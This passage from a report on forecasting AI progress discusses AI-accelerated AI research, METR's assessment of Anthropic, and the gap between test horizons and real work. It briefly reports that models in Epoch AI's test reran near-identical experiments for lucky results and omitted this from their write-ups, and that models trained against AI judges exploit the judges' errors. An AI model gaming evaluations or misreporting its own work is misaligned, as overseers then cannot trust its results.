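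The easier of the two main approaches is to save records of past work and have the model read them. Wang and colleagues showed that a model could learn this way from hundreds of past experiments without any change to its weights. Records from other research settings also helped, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The harder approach is to update the weights continually without making the model forget its earlier skills. There is less evidence that this works at frontier scale, and the flat results over 30 playthroughs of a board game show that more experience alone isn't enough.

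A suitable forecasting target would be a frontier model that does an unfamiliar job clearly better after a month of experience, keeps the improvement in new sessions and loses none of its earlier skills. The base rates give a rough starting estimate. If researchers are trying 20 independent methods and each has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Multiplying by an 80% chance that it arrives in time gives 51%. The estimate falls to 32% with 10 methods and rises to 70% with 40.

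Many of the methods probably share weaknesses, so the number of independent attempts is smaller than the number of papers. But the 5% comes from small changes to the transformer, whereas this problem has attracted far more effort, and the easier approach already works in some cases. A reasonable estimate is about 75% by the end of 2032 if either approach counts, and about 50% if the model has to update its weights.

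**Training on tasks without checkable answers.** Software can check a proof or a program, but a business plan or a research proposal needs a judge. RLHF already uses people for this, but they are slow and expensive, and they may reward work that merely looks good. Developers could use AI judges instead, if those judges were accurate enough.

Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using their outcome predictor to reward a model for proposing better research ideas. The predictor is right 77% of the time on published ideas and 64% on unpublished ones, which provides some signal, but a model in training will also learn to exploit its mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that their automated marking of open-ended answers agreed only moderately with human marking. According to Genewein and colleagues, the wider problem of producing good feedback as fast as AI systems improve is unsolved.

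RLHF is already in use, but it is uncertain how far this kind of training can go. One question to forecast is whether, by the end of 2032, blind expert ratings will show frontier models improving as quickly at work such as legal strategy and research planning as at programming. A probability of about 40% seems reasonable. The estimate should rise if an AI judge stays accurate on new, unpublished work and if blind expert ratings confirm the gains from training with that judge.

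## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

People did nearly all the research behind the past trends in algorithms, test scores and time horizons. If AI takes over much of that work, it could cause a *structural break*, a lasting change in the process behind a trend, after which the old rate no longer applies. At twice the old rate, progress that would have taken six years would take three. Faster research could also produce better AI, which would speed up research again.

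*Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI tools speed up AI progress, relative to an earlier period. A forecaster needs to know how large it is now and whether it will grow, shrink or stay the same.

### A minimal model

Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of ideas and testing them. Progress therefore depends on their labour, on the compute they have for experiments, and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find:

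g_A = k × L^0.55 × K^0.45 × A^(−β)

Here g_A is the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, measured in natural logarithms. L is research labour, including work that AI does, K is compute for experiments, A is the efficiency reached so far and k is a constant. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 come from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this model to Anthropic.

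Suppose AI doubles every researcher's output but the company has no more chips for experiments. Algorithmic progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less, because much of it comes from larger training runs. If algorithmic efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year and training compute fourfold, effective compute was growing 14-fold a year. With the speedup, it grows 25-fold a year, which means its logarithm grows only 22% faster.

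In this example, doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute would take nearly eight times the labour. Cotra, who treats labour and experimental compute as equally important, estimates that it would take four to nine times the labour at first. She expects this to rise to perhaps ten times after several months, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

For the same reason, the speed-up from a one-off boost fades. Suppose staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year and experimental compute grows fourfold, and this is just enough to keep efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, which implies a β of about 0.7. A tool that doubled researchers' output once and never improved would then make algorithmic progress 46% faster at first, 15% faster after a year and 6% faster after two. In the long run, algorithms would be about five months ahead of where they would have been without the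 tool.

Progress keeps accelerating only while:

0.55 × g_L + 0.45 × g_K > β × g_A

The left side is the combined growth of labour and experimental compute, and the right side is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Hiring more people has kept the two sides roughly equal. AI could make the left side larger, because its contribution to research can grow much faster than a human workforce can.

A stricter condition applies if compute stops growing. Better algorithms alone would then have to let AI do enough extra research to outpace the growing difficulty of making progress. With a β of 0.7, every doubling of efficiency would need to raise research labour about 2.4-fold. Running twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips wouldn't be enough, so each copy would also have to get better.

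Adding copies of an AI also speeds up research less than proportionally, because the copies duplicate work and wait for one another's results. Cotra points out that ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one, so a tenfold uplift means each researcher working ten times as fast, not having nine assistants. If doubling the number of copies raised useful labour only 1.5-fold, 100 times as many copies would do 15 times the work and make algorithmic progress 4.4 times as fast.

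Even that may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Some questions might be answerable only with a large experiment, and extra researchers, whether human or AI, would then have to wait for chips.

### How much faster do researchers work?

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one where a company would be indifferent between keeping AI and having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research doubted that Anthropic's models were providing that much.

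A controlled trial should be the best way to measure how much AI speeds up developers' work. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the people AI helped most. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

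Surveys are easier to run but depend on people judging their own productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different groups, but the discrepancy is a good reason to discount self-reports. METR (2026) also criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff that month, finding that its small sample, vague questions and framing left it with little value as evidence.

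The amount of code written can be counted precisely, but it is a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold increase still implies an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this estimate.

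Cotra reports that Anthropic staff were informally describing an uplift of about twelvefold by autumn. She infers a similar uplift, tenfold, from the company's overall pace, but this assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR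 couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
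| Anthropic's models, with other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making nearly two years of ordinary progress in one. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 seems to rule out a steady pace, but other reasonable analyses bring the figure down to 1.1, so the interval understates how much the result depends on the choice of method. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

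METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers said AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

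Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

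There is some reason to think that Anthropic wasn't simply advertising its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

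### What else could explain the faster pace

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread that has continued into 2026, suggests that Anthropic was catching up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning gave each company a single boost at a different time. That would explain why the figure for all developers is lower, and it would give no reason to expect further acceleration.

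Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger model, followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the graph well. If that is right, a forecaster who extends a line through the jump would overestimate progress in later years.

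Experimental compute is another candidate. In the minimal model, if experimental compute grows fourfold over a year, research labour would have to grow almost 50-fold to keep overall progress at double speed for that year. That is hard to believe, so either ideas get harder to find more slowly than the model assumes, or something besides AI labour contributed.

Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute both double, software progress doubles too, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its main training run any faster. But Tadepalli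 infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and didn't see the internal data that METR saw.

The difference matters most after 2028. If the faster pace depends on extra experiments, a shortage of chips or money would slow it down. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a twofold speed-up without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of the worry about such shortages, but that a bottleneck could easily appear later. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

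### The AI Futures Model

The best-known forecast that includes this feedback is the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model. It simulates many possible futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as how quickly AI gains *research taste*, or skill at choosing what to investigate. In each simulation, progress speeds up as AI automates more of AI research.

The group had already shortened its timelines early in 2026. By August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance of a *superhuman AI researcher* before 2029. This is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

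In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) moved that milestone to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their largest single reason was METR's assessment, from which they inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure.

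They compared several ways of turning that estimate into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained from each index point | July or December 2027 |
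| Davidson's simple feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes the recent faster pace continues without further acceleration. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings.

As a hypothetical example, if labour uplift rose from threefold to twelvefold in a year and kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 100-fold about 18 months later. The forecaster still has to decide what level of uplift counts as replacing people. Lifland and colleagues think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, but that the self-reports may be too high.

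The automation method uses a graph from Anthropic that shows how much of the company's research AI does with different amounts of human help. Like the labour method, it doesn't allow for automation speeding up later progress. It also works best if the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which seems unlikely.

For the index method, Lifland and colleagues reason that each additional point on the capability index has recently multiplied research uplift by more than the previous point did, and they extend that increase in a straight line. This gives December 2027 if they accept the self-reported uplift, and July if they assume that meaningful automation began only in the past year.

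Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone. The date for a superhuman researcher therefore depends on an assumption Davidson considers far from certain.

The last method discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's findings. Also requiring simulations to show AI speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 gives later dates, because it rules out many of those in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

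The six methods mostly agree on 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data about itself. An error in either would move several of the dates together.

Lifland and colleagues also admit that their model underestimated the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. They hadn't reached firm conclusions about why the forecast was too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also been cautious, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

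A result this surprising could mean that the model, the measurement, or both were wrong. Discarding the simulations that don't fit means assuming the measurement is correct. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance of such a speed-up, and thinks METR would report one 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After METR's report, the probability should rise to 20%. Both probabilities would be higher for someone with less confidence in the original model, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to justify treating 1.7 as a fact.

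### Evidence for a smaller effect

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The technology news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

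The steady index is stronger evidence than the 88%, because a person who directs ten agents is still involved in every change but may get far more done than before. The index includes all the effects of automation, so its steadiness is harder to explain away, though a modest recent speed-up could be too small to distinguish from noise.

But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents now control some of the compute for developing future Gemini models. The situation may have changed since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing automated parts of the work that hadn't yet raised the overall pace. Without a new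 measurement, the October finding deserves more weight than an interview.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can make a research discovery without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen and in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its approach made training much slower. After correcting for this, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

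Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky results. This can make a useless method look like an impressive improvement. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The models' write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out, so people would have to check everything, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

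Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding it. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

However, the test covers only one invention, and Epoch AI compared the models with a published success rather than with what a typical research team would achieve on the same budget. That comparison is harsh, because most human ideas fail too. The test also measured AI working alone, while METR assessed a company in which people and AI work together. AI could double the pace of research by running experiments and writing code long before it can invent a training method by itself.

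METR measured that kind of help in a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released four months apart. Because everyone had AI, nobody had to agree to work without it, which avoided the main problem with METR's earlier trial.

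The pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Making a script faster is also the kind of task AI does best, because a computer can measure every attempt. Even if the same uplift applied to all research labour, under the minimal model algorithmic progress would be only 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

### Adding the feedback to a forecast

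One practical approach is to express each possible path as years of progress at the old rate. Starting from METR's figure of 1.9 in November 2026, the six years to November 2032 could bring:

| What happens to the pace | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---:|
| It returns to normal immediately | 6 |
| It falls steadily back to normal over two years | 6.9 |
| It stays at 1.9 | 11.4 |
| It doubles every two years | 38 |

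The first two rows hardly differ, so a brief acceleration in 2026 matters little by itself. A forecast for 2032 depends much more on whether the pace keeps rising. The evidence for a faster pace at Anthropic is fairly good, but the evidence that it will keep rising is mostly theoretical. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but shortages of compute or money, or harder ideas, could still slow progress in the five years after that.

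Forecasters can easily count AI's acceleration of research twice. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, comes from recent models, so it already includes much of whatever help AI gave their developers. To avoid this, they can either apply the acceleration to an older trend or extend the recent trend unchanged. Speeding up the recent trend further makes sense only if AI's contribution will grow beyond its present level.

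Another year of data may not be enough to tell whether the pace is increasing. If the pace doubled every two years, it would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 times the old rate by November 2027, still within METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

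## Translating test results into practical ability

In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A month later, METR reported that the best public models had a 50% chance of completing test tasks that take people up to 27 hours. A forecast of when AI will complete a year-long research project unaided can shift by years depending on which figure it starts from.

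Many forecasts treat "will score X on the test" as if it meant "will be able to do Y at work". In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) calls it a myth that METR's chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

### Why work is harder than tests

Most tests use tasks that a computer can grade. These are also the easiest tasks to train on, so models get the most practice at the kind of work that tests contain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that real workplace tasks often depend on one another, and that the goal may change halfway through.

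Models can also lack context that employees have. An employee fixing a bug in an export tool may know that one large customer relies on the old file format. A model that sees only the code could fix the bug and pass every test, but break the customer's system. Lack of context is part of the reason METR's contractors took so much longer than the maintainers of the same software.

Quality can also be hard to judge. Two managers may disagree about whether a strategy memo is good, and the results of following it may take a year to appear. Lee points out that we struggle to judge human workers on such tasks too. Testing gets more expensive as tasks get longer. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

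Many jobs also need far more than a 50% success rate. A model with a 27-hour horizon and the success curve from the earlier example (slope 0.86) would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about eight minutes. Reaching 99% on 27-hour tasks would take another 7.7 doublings, which is 2.3 years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 4.5 years if it doubles every seven months. Nobody has measured the curve well at 99%, so these figures are only rough estimates of the delay.

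The gap between test results and practical ability widens when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If an AI gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Completing it 90% of the time requires a success rate of about 99.5% per step, which means reducing the error rate by a factor of about 9.5. If the error rate halves every year, that takes a little over three years.

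An agent that caught and repaired four out of five of its mistakes would do much better, because only 1% of steps would go wrong and it would finish 82% of the time. Uneven ability lowers the completion rate. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Suppose an AI succeeds 99% of the time on 19 steps and 10% of the time on the last one. It still averages about 95% per step, but it finishes only 8% of the time.

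### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to measure the gap between test results and practical ability, because people can review the same code that automatic tests check. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the human-written tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge into the project. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken, so the passing code still saved time.

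A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. However, unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, and one round of comments would probably remove some of the gap.

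Speed trials instead measure whether AI helps a person who remains in charge. In METR's first trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and AI slowed them down by 20%. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

METR updated its estimates in February 2026. Developers who returned for the later trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and both estimates probably understate the benefit because some developers refused to take part. Still, the estimated effect changed direction within about a year, which is a reason not to permanently discount test results based on the 2025 slowdown.

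### Freelance projects and matters of judgment

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is closer to ordinary paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

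In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. This is the best evidence that performance on realistic work can improve as fast as test scores, because people judge the results, the projects are messy, and many of them have no answer that a computer could check.

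A rough calculation can put the index on the same scale as METR's tests by treating every project as if it took 11.5 hours and using the success curve with a slope of 0.86. On these assumptions, the best agent's 50% horizon on freelance work rose from about 10 minutes in October 2025 to 7.6 hours in November 2026. METR's tests gave 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and up to 27 hours for the best public models now, so the gap between tests and work shrank from about 14-fold to 3.5-fold. Only the direction of this change deserves much confidence, because the slope is borrowed and METR changed its tasks in between.

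The index also leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require working in a team or going back and forth with a client. A freelancer's brief is much more complete than the instructions most employees get.

METR's November report included some tasks that depend more on judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested at coding and optimisation. Models did worse when designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

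AI models have improved even at judgment-heavy work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Because these ratings are broad categories rather than points on a scale, forecasters can't use them to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore need wide error bars for judgment-heavy work, but they have no good reason to assume that AI has stopped improving at it.

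### What OpenAI and Google see inside their own companies

Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the companies' own models into time horizons, then compares these with the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. With the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

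Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The OpenAI data comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The other rows come from fitting a METR-style success curve to those two rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

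| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The implied 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison. It barely grew, which fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. Whether AI at work appears to be improving quickly or hardly becoming more reliable therefore depends on the success rate used.

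The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's implied 2.2 hours, and part of that difference may be due to differences between the companies' models. At 80%, the gap is larger, though probably smaller than 133-fold. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so 27 hours at 50% suggests roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%, which is 22 to 34 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

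One of the three objections Naam considers is that the capability index may be the wrong measure to convert into hours. This objection has some merit, because the 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction and seems to be well above what METR's own tests would give at 80% success. But the gap is still large if METR's measurements are used instead.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the ratio for OpenAI falls from 133 to 33 when Naam compares OpenAI with its own models instead of the best model from any company, but it can't explain the remaining 33. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check whether its agents do much better on daily work.

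The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to use a dataset it has no permission to open, or to reproduce a result that was wrong in the first place. Such tasks put a ceiling on the success rate however capable the agent is, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to a ceiling. Fitting OpenAI's October figures again, on the assumption that some share of the tasks is impossible, gives these horizons for the rest:

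| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the others |
|---:|---:|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 44 minutes |
| 40% | 2.4 hours |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the gap would shrink almost threefold but would still be far from closed. Impossible tasks could account for most of the gap only if they made up roughly half of the tasks researchers assign.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, which could be just as big a problem. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. OpenAI warned that such changes may have affected the comparison between March and October. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of the same length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for running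 and serving models.

Human help also makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The two claims are compatible, because an agent that needs a researcher to answer two questions during a three-day task still saves the researcher most of the three days.

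The evidence from Google, that people remained involved in AI research, is harder to compare. People would remain involved if AI systems could complete only short tasks without help, but also if the systems could complete long ones and company rules required a person to approve each change.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But companies still have to redesign jobs, decide who is responsible for mistakes and earn customers' trust, and better models don't speed up that work much.

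Most of this argument concerns adoption and effects, so it shouldn't make us forecast later dates for AI capabilities. The exception is the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's judgment tasks are evidence that the chasm exists, and OpenAI's figures at 80% success suggest that it may be growing.

The Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence that the gap between test results and practical ability is not growing everywhere. Scores on it rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, even though people judge the projects and many of them are creative. Agents can also be valuable well before they are reliable. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep frontier coding agents, even though the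 agents needed help with more than half of the longer tasks.

Companies could also narrow the gap between test results and practical ability by changing how they organise work. They can write clearer instructions, give agents access to company records and build automatic checks for work that used to depend on someone's opinion. These changes make workplace tasks more like test tasks, so the same model succeeds more often. What AI can do at work in 2032 will therefore depend partly on how the work is organised, and a forecast's resolution rule should specify whether the employer may adapt the job to suit the AI.

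### Using a discount that changes over time

Dividing the test horizon by a fixed number, as in the earlier correction for experienced employees, delays every date by the same amount. A 12-fold gap adds 13 months on the fast trend and 25 months on the slow one.

A fixed discount assumes that every cause of the gap lasts. Some probably won't. Agents with access to a company's files will be missing less context, and an agent that checks its own work loses less to long chains. Other causes may persist, especially if developers don't find a good way to train models on work without checkable answers. A changing discount allows for either possibility:

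W(t) = H(t) / G(t), where G(t) = G₀ × 2^(−t/k)

Here W is the horizon at work, H is the horizon on tests, and G is the gap between them. G₀ is today's gap, and *k* is the time the gap takes to halve. G should stop at 1, where the two horizons are equal. *k* is negative if the gap is growing.

The next table applies this to a software or research project that would take one person a work-year (2,000 hours), at 50% success. It starts in November 2026 from 27 hours on tests and a 12-fold gap:

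| What happens to the gap | Tests double every 3.6 months | Tests double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| There is no gap | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| It halves every year | February 2029 | July 2030 |
| It stays 12-fold | October 2029 | August 2032 |
| It doubles every two years | May 2030 | December 2034 |

On the slow trend, a gap between test results and practical ability that halves every year has just closed by July 2030, so it adds no delay to the forecast. A fixed gap adds about two years, and a growing gap adds more than four. On the fast trend, the whole range is only 19 months. The discount applied to test results therefore matters most to a forecaster who expects slow progress on tests.

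The available evidence conflicts on which row to use. The Remote Labor Index suggests a gap that halved about twice in 13 months, while OpenAI's 50% horizon grew more slowly than METR's, which implies a growing gap. If OpenAI's horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach a work-year in December 2030. The index uses a fixed set of projects, so changes in what people delegate can't distort it, but OpenAI's tasks are much closer to the project in the forecast. A reasonable approach is to give most of the weight to the two middle rows and some to the last, then adjust the weights as new measurements arrive.

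A forecaster can improve on this by estimating the gap for the particular job. This means testing models released at different times on the same real tasks, with the same graders and the same rule about human help. Two measurements a year apart would show whether the gap was shrinking, if they used enough tasks to distinguish a real change from luck.

Forecasts should estimate reliability separately. Starting from OpenAI's 16 minutes, the length of task AI can complete with 80% success would reach a work-year in late 2030 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but would take about 20 years if it doubled every 19 months. The slower rate comes from a three-minute change between two rough estimates, so it is weak grounds for predicting the 2040s. But the data can't rule out slow progress, and a forecast that AI will complete a year-long project dependably by 2032 deserves a much lower probability than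 one that it will succeed half the time.

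## Using expert surveys, forecasting panels and markets

Forecasters rely partly on judgment to decide whether a gap will shrink or grow, which growth curve to use for time horizons, and how likely a new training method is to work. Asking several people is better than trusting one, if only because their disagreement shows how uncertain the answer is.

### Collecting and combining judgments

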